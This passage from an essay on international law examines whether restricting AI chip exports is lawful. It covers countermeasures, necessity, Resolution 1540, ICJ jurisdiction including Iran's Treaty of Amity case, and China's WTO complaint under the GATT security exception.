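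The coalition has a serious reason to restrict outsiders' access to chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that all NATO members and China have signed but some less capable states have not. If one of these states obtained enough chips to match the leaders, parties might withdraw to avoid falling behind. On this reasoning, selling chips to outsiders could destroy the treaty even if every party obeyed it. Finke recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawal, because the fastest a frontier data centre has been built is about four months.

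But that reason applies to outsiders whose chips nobody monitors, and the draft's presumption of refusal also covers outsiders that accept monitoring. The commentary does propose a special arrangement for Taiwan, which could declare itself bound and accept inspections without becoming a party, as it does for nuclear technology. The coalition could better answer a charge of coercion if it offered every outsider the same terms. A state could then obtain chips by accepting the safety rules, without joining an organisation whose governing council would initially consist of only the United States and China.

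### Resolution 1540 and the veto

Unlike a treaty, the Security Council can bind nearly every state whether or not that state agrees. It used this power in Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004 after the discovery of a network that had sold Pakistani nuclear technology abroad. The resolution requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, and to have effective controls on the export, transit and re-export of related materials. India and Pakistan were among the governments that worried about the Council legislating for the whole world, although Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour.

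Resolution 1540 may already cover some AI chips. Its definition of related materials includes equipment that is on national control lists and could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States could therefore argue that Malaysia must have controls to stop advanced chips from reaching a terrorist group that wants to design a pathogen. But the resolution deals with non-state actors and would not require Malaysia to refuse chips to a foreign army or an ordinary Chinese cloud company.

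A similar resolution on AI could require every state to track large groups of chips and license their export. It would remove the objection that allies had acted without the Council. It would also remove much of the dispute over jurisdiction, because Brazil and Malaysia would be regulating their own data centres under a duty that also bound the United States and China.

Such a resolution would need at least nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The veto leaves the Council unable to authorise or prohibit restrictions that the United States and China impose on each other. China could veto approval of the American chip controls, for example, and the United States could veto their condemnation. Each could vote even on sanctions against itself, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in certain votes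 on peaceful settlement. The Council could more easily agree on rules against terrorists, or against a smaller state whose AI programme alarmed all five permanent members.

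## Legal justifications and the courts that could rule

A state that breaks an obligation by cutting off chips may still have acted lawfully, because international law excuses some breaches. Apart from self-defence, which is a response to an armed attack, the excuses most relevant to chips are countermeasures, necessity and the security exceptions in trade agreements. The United States does not appear to have defended its chip controls as countermeasures or on grounds of necessity, and it does not need to if the controls break no obligation.

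### An embargo in answer to cyber-attacks

State A has promised by treaty to let state B buy 10,000 AI chips a year. Hackers in B's army shut down A's hospitals for a week, and A holds back the next shipment. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, A's embargo is a lawful countermeasure if it meets these conditions:

- B has already breached an obligation it owes to A. Closing hospitals probably qualifies, but spying may not, because governments disagree about whether it is unlawful.
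- A has called on B to stop or make amends, told B what it plans to do and offered to negotiate. In an urgent case A may act before giving notice of its plans.
- The embargo is proportionate to the injury, considering the gravity of B's act and the rights at stake.
- A is trying to make B comply, not to punish it, and resumes deliveries once B has done so. As far as possible, A must choose measures that allow this.

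The International Court of Justice applied similar conditions in 1997 to a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned work it had agreed by treaty to carry out with Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The court found that Hungary had broken the treaty first, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

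By that standard, A could probably withhold a shipment until B compensated the hospitals, but it could not use one attack to justify a permanent embargo. Reversibility is a smaller obstacle, because A can deliver the chips later. B's developers would not get the lost months back, but the Commission accepts that a state cannot always undo every effect of a countermeasure.

A countermeasure by state A against state B excuses only the breach of obligations that A owes to B. If A orders a Norwegian data centre to drop customers from B, A needs a separate legal basis for that order, because Norway has done nothing wrong. Countermeasures would therefore be a poor defence for much of the November 2026 chip rule, which applies largely in third states.

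### Why prevention fits countermeasures badly

Most chip controls are meant to prevent something that has not happened yet. Steinfeld's *CHIPS, China and Choke Points* quotes a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and "over time, degrade their battlefield capabilities". The United States restricted sales to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020 in response to China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry.

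Neither reason is based on a breach of international law by China. A state may build up its army unless it has accepted a limit, so an embargo based on military use normally fails the first condition for a countermeasure. This could change if the state under embargo used the chips in a weapons programme that a treaty forbids, or had already attacked the state imposing the embargo.

A has the same problem if it acts out of fear of dangerous AI, because no treaty in force prohibits a state from training a superintelligent model. A's best argument would rely on the customary duty of states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not cause serious harm abroad. A could argue that B is already breaching this duty by allowing a risky training run without adequate safeguards, even though nobody has been hurt yet. But states developed the duty mainly for dangers such as pollution,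 and they have not agreed what care it requires of an AI developer. A treaty that limited training, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, would let its parties point to a much clearer breach.

A preventive embargo also has no obvious end point. B can end a countermeasure by paying for the hospitals. But if A fears what B might build in five years, B can satisfy A only by giving up something it is legally free to do. A's demand would then start to look like the coercion that the duty of non-intervention forbids.

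### Help from states that were not attacked

State C, an ally of A, might want to suspend its own chip treaty with B. In 2001 the International Law Commission left open whether a state that is not itself injured, such as C, may take countermeasures. It preserved the right of such states to take "lawful measures" when a breach affects the international community as a whole, but did not say whether these include measures that would otherwise be unlawful. It considered state practice too sparse to settle the point.

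Governments still disagree about whether states may take countermeasures to help another state that is the victim of a cyber operation. Estonia's president said in 2019 that they could, while France rejected such collective countermeasures the same year. Canada said in 2022 that there was not yet enough state practice or opinio juris (states' belief that the law allows them) to support collective countermeasures.

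After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many states that it had not attacked cut off its supplies of chips and other technology. This added to the state practice that C could cite, but the states' legal explanations are less helpful to C. When a group of World Trade Organization (WTO) members announced in March 2022 that they might withdraw trade privileges from Russia, they cited their own essential security interests, which is the wording of a trade exception. C would have a stronger legal position if it stopped only sales that it had never promised.

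### Necessity

Unlike countermeasures, necessity requires no earlier breach by the target, so it suits preventive measures better. But the International Law Commission deliberately made it narrow. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the target or of the international community. A state cannot rely on necessity if it helped to create the danger.

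| Reason for A's embargo | As a countermeasure | As necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks by B | Plausible, if A can prove that B was responsible | Unlikely, since A can usually protect its networks in other ways |
| B's military use of chips | No, unless B has broken a limit it accepted or has attacked A | Only against a specific and imminent danger |
| Dangerous AI in B | Doubtful, because the rules B might be breaking are unclear | Possible in principle, but very hard to prove |

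Hungary pleaded necessity in the Danube case, arguing that the dams threatened the environment and Budapest's water supply. The judges agreed that a state's environment could be an essential interest, but found that the dangers were too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them. They added that a distant danger may count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable.

A state that feared a superintelligent model could use that last point, but it would have to show that B's project was certain to cause a catastrophe unless stopped, and experts disagree about that. The Commission's commentary is slightly less strict, since it allows some scientific uncertainty if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

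Even with such evidence, A would have to explain why inspections or agreed safety limits would not work. B could also reply that A had helped create the danger by selling B chips for years and letting its own companies race to build the same systems. The Commission excludes the defence only where the contribution was substantial, but any leading AI power would find this argument awkward to answer.

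### Why no international court has ruled

The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have consented. They can agree to submit a particular dispute, join a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or make a general declaration accepting its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general declaration after the judges decided they could hear Nicaragua's case against it. China has no such declaration, so it cannot sue or be sued on that basis.

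The Netherlands and Japan have made declarations accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and another state with a declaration might in principle sue them over their restrictions on exports of chipmaking equipment. But the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that is not a party to it. In 1995 it refused for this reason to rule on Portugal's claim that Australia had acted unlawfully by making a treaty with Indonesia over East Timor's waters. A claim that the Netherlands had joined an unlawful American embargo could fail for the same reason.

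### Iran's case under the Treaty of Amity

A bilateral treaty can provide the missing consent to the Court's jurisdiction, as Nicaragua's treaty with the United States did for its claim under that treaty against the 1985 trade embargo. The United States and Iran signed a Treaty of Amity in 1955 that protected commerce between them and allowed either state to take disputes about the treaty to the Court. The treaty remained in force after the 1979 revolution. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran had limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States began to restore the sanctions, and Iran sued under the treaty on 16 July.

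On 3 October 2018 the judges ordered provisional measures, which protect a party's rights until the final judgment. According to The Algemeiner's *US to Challenge World Court’s Jurisdiction in Iran Sanctions Case*, the order required the United States to ensure that its sanctions did not affect humanitarian aid or civil aviation safety. The order covered medicines, medical devices, food and farm products, and the spare parts, maintenance and repairs that airliners need to fly safely. The judges left the rest of the sanctions in place. They recognised that the treaty's security exceptions might cover some of the measures and limited the order to goods and services whose absence could endanger lives.

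A similar order could protect a foreign hospital that lost access to a diagnostic model or to software updates for its scanners, if a treaty covered the service. It would be less likely to help a company that could no longer buy chips for a chatbot, because money could usually compensate for that loss later.

The United States responded to the order the same day by announcing that it would leave the treaty, which required a year's notice. The case continued because the treaty was in force when Iran sued. On 3 February 2021 the judges rejected all the American objections and found that the court had jurisdiction, according to The News' *ICJ says it can hear Iran-US sanctions case*.

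One of those objections bears on chip controls. The United States argued that most of the sanctions affected trade between Iran and third countries, which the treaty did not protect. The judges left that question for the final judgment. If they reach it, they may have to decide how far a promise of free commerce with one state limits measures that stop companies in third countries from trading with that state.

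In September 2023, the International Court of Justice gave the United States more time to file its last written argument in Iran's case against the United States, over Iran's objection (*Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity*, 2023). The United States filed it by the new deadline of 15 December 2023, according to the Court's annual report (2024). No hearing or judgment on the merits appears to have followed.

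In March 2023, the Court ruled in another case under the same treaty, about Iranian assets that the United States had frozen. The Court rejected the American defence that the measures were necessary for the country's essential security. *Between Procedure and Substance* (Ebrahimi, 2026) discusses that rejection and the Court's approach to compensation. Fakti reports deadlines of 25 November 2026 for Iran's next written argument and 25 August 2027 for the American reply.

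The United States has comparable treaties with allies including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, but not with China. The states that could most easily sue over a sudden cut-off are therefore among those least likely to face one. The United States could also give notice to end such a treaty once a case began, as it did with Iran.

### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

The only live international case against the American chip controls concerns trade law. China began the case, numbered DS615, at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022, two months after the first major controls. It did so by requesting consultations, the talks that must come before litigation, and last expanded its complaint in January 2025. The US Trade Representative's page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending.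 Jaffe (2026), in the Georgetown law journal article *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, writes that it has not yet reached a panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court.

China relies mainly on two provisions of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article I is a most-favoured-nation clause that covers exports as well as imports. Article XI generally forbids bans and quantitative restrictions on exports, including those imposed through licences. A rule that lets a company ship chips freely to Germany but creates a presumption that licences for China will be refused appears to conflict with both. China also accuses the United States of restricting civilian goods to preserve its technological lead and of compelling other WTO members to do the same.

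In reply, the United States called national security issues "political matters not susceptible to review" by the WTO. It let Taiwan join the talks because of Taiwan's large share of the chip market, but rejected Russia's request, citing the invasion of Ukraine and doubting Russia's interest in the matter.

Jaffe found almost no case law on whether security-based export controls break these two promises. GATT members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint in 1949 by relying on the security exception, without analysing Article I. South Korea challenged Japanese controls on chipmaking materials in 2019 but withdrew the case in 2023 before a ruling.

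### The security exception

If the controls break a trade promise, the United States will rely on GATT Article XXI, which lets a member do whatever "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain listed circumstances. The two that could apply to chips are trade in arms and in other goods for "supplying a military establishment", and measures "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

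The United States says the exception is self-judging, meaning that each member decides whether its own measure qualifies. The words "it considers necessary", which were missing from the exception in Nicaragua's treaty, support this view.

A WTO panel interpreted Article XXI for the first time in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting road and rail shipments from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia said the panel had no power to review its security measures, and the United States also argued that a panel could not judge them. The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether an emergency existed, but it left the choice of measures largely to Russia, as long as Russia acted in good faith and its measures could plausibly protect the security interest it claimed. Russia met this test easily because of its armed conflict with Ukraine.

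Later panels used the test to reject some security defences. In 2020, one panel found no plausible link between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari sports and other programmes. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and against an American rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry the label "China", because they found no emergency serious enough to excuse either measure. The panel in the Hong Kong case said such an emergency required "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations.

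For that reason, Jaffe expects the United States to struggle if it claims that its rivalry with China is an emergency. He thinks it would do better to argue that its restrictions keep goods from a military establishment, since that part of Article XXI does not require an emergency. He cites a scholar's proposal that panels consider how likely the goods are to reach an army, how sensitive they are, and whether there is military tension. Press reports that Chinese military bodies obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls would help the American case.

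China can answer with an argument that Czechoslovakia made in 1949, when it distinguished a military establishment from the much wider idea of "war potential". Almost any advanced industry adds to war potential, so an exception that covered it would leave the rule with little effect. The same objection applies to the November 2026 chip rule, which covers carmakers as well as military contractors.

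Jaffe calls China's case a "close call" and puts the American defence "somewhere between likely and a close call". Both assessments seem fair for the controls of 2022 and 2023, which the United States tied closely to military use. The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 is harder to defend because of its fee and its stated aim of keeping the United States ahead. Jaffe leaves the controls' effects on trade outside the United States for further study.

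China could have asked for a panel in early 2023, since a complainant normally has to wait only 60 days, and it has not publicly explained why it did not. Winning might achieve little, because the United States could stop an adverse ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* explains that the United States has blocked new appointments to the body, arguing that it exceeded its powers. China may also not want a panel to narrow an exception that it could need for its own controls on rare earths. It has retaliated instead, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024.

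### What a trade ruling could show about the Charter

A WTO panel decides whether a member has broken a trade agreement. It would not rule on whether the chip controls are coercion, violate sovereign equality or exceed American jurisdiction. If China won, the controls would be unlawful under the GATT but could still be consistent with the Charter.

A ruling for China that the restrictions breach the GATT could still support a claim of unlawful intervention, because the breach would be the unlawful measure that Helal's test requires. China would also have to identify a demand.

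An American victory would prove even less about the Charter, because Article XXI excuses only breaches of the GATT. But a panel that accepted the military argument would have found the stated purpose at least plausible, and the United States could cite that finding to rebut a claim that it was trying to dictate Chinese policy.

The GATT also covers only goods. China's complaint includes a claim under the WTO's agreement on services, but that claim concerns how the United States administers its controls. The services agreement mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell in another member's market. It would offer little protection to a foreign ministry that had lost access to an American model, because the ministry would be a customer.

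### Asking for an advisory opinion

The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the consent of the states involved. The opinion would not be binding but would carry great authority. Under Article 96 of the Charter, the Assembly may ask about "any legal question", and recent requests have concerned the Occupied Palestinian Territory and climate change, according to the International Court of Justice (2025). A request would probably win enough votes. The Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask about nuclear weapons in 1994, and it created the annual day against unilateral coercive measures by a wider margin in June 2025.

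The wording would matter a great deal. If the Assembly asked whether "unilateral coercive measures" are lawful, it would assume the main point in dispute, which is whether withholding chips is coercive. It could ask instead:

- whether a state may withhold AI infrastructure to make another state change a policy that it is free to decide;
- whether a state may control how foreign companies use chips abroad because the chips were made with its technology;
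- whether a state has any duty to give notice before it cuts off a service on which another state's hospitals depend.

The United States would probably object that a request for an advisory opinion was really about its dispute with China. The International Court of Justice can decline to answer for compelling reasons, but it has never refused a request from the General Assembly on those grounds. In 2019 it rejected a similar objection from Britain and gave an opinion on Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius.

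The judges of the International Court of Justice might avoid a clear answer in an advisory opinion. In 1996 they could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. An opinion could also go against the governments that asked for it, for example by confirming that states may refuse to sell AI infrastructure for security reasons.

No government appears to have proposed asking the Court for an advisory opinion on access to AI. The closest precedent is from 1962, when Cuba tried unsuccessfully to have the Security Council ask the Court about regional sanctions. China has the diplomatic support to seek an opinion, but if the judges ruled against American controls on foreign-made chips, their reasoning would probably also cover China's rare earth controls of October 2025.
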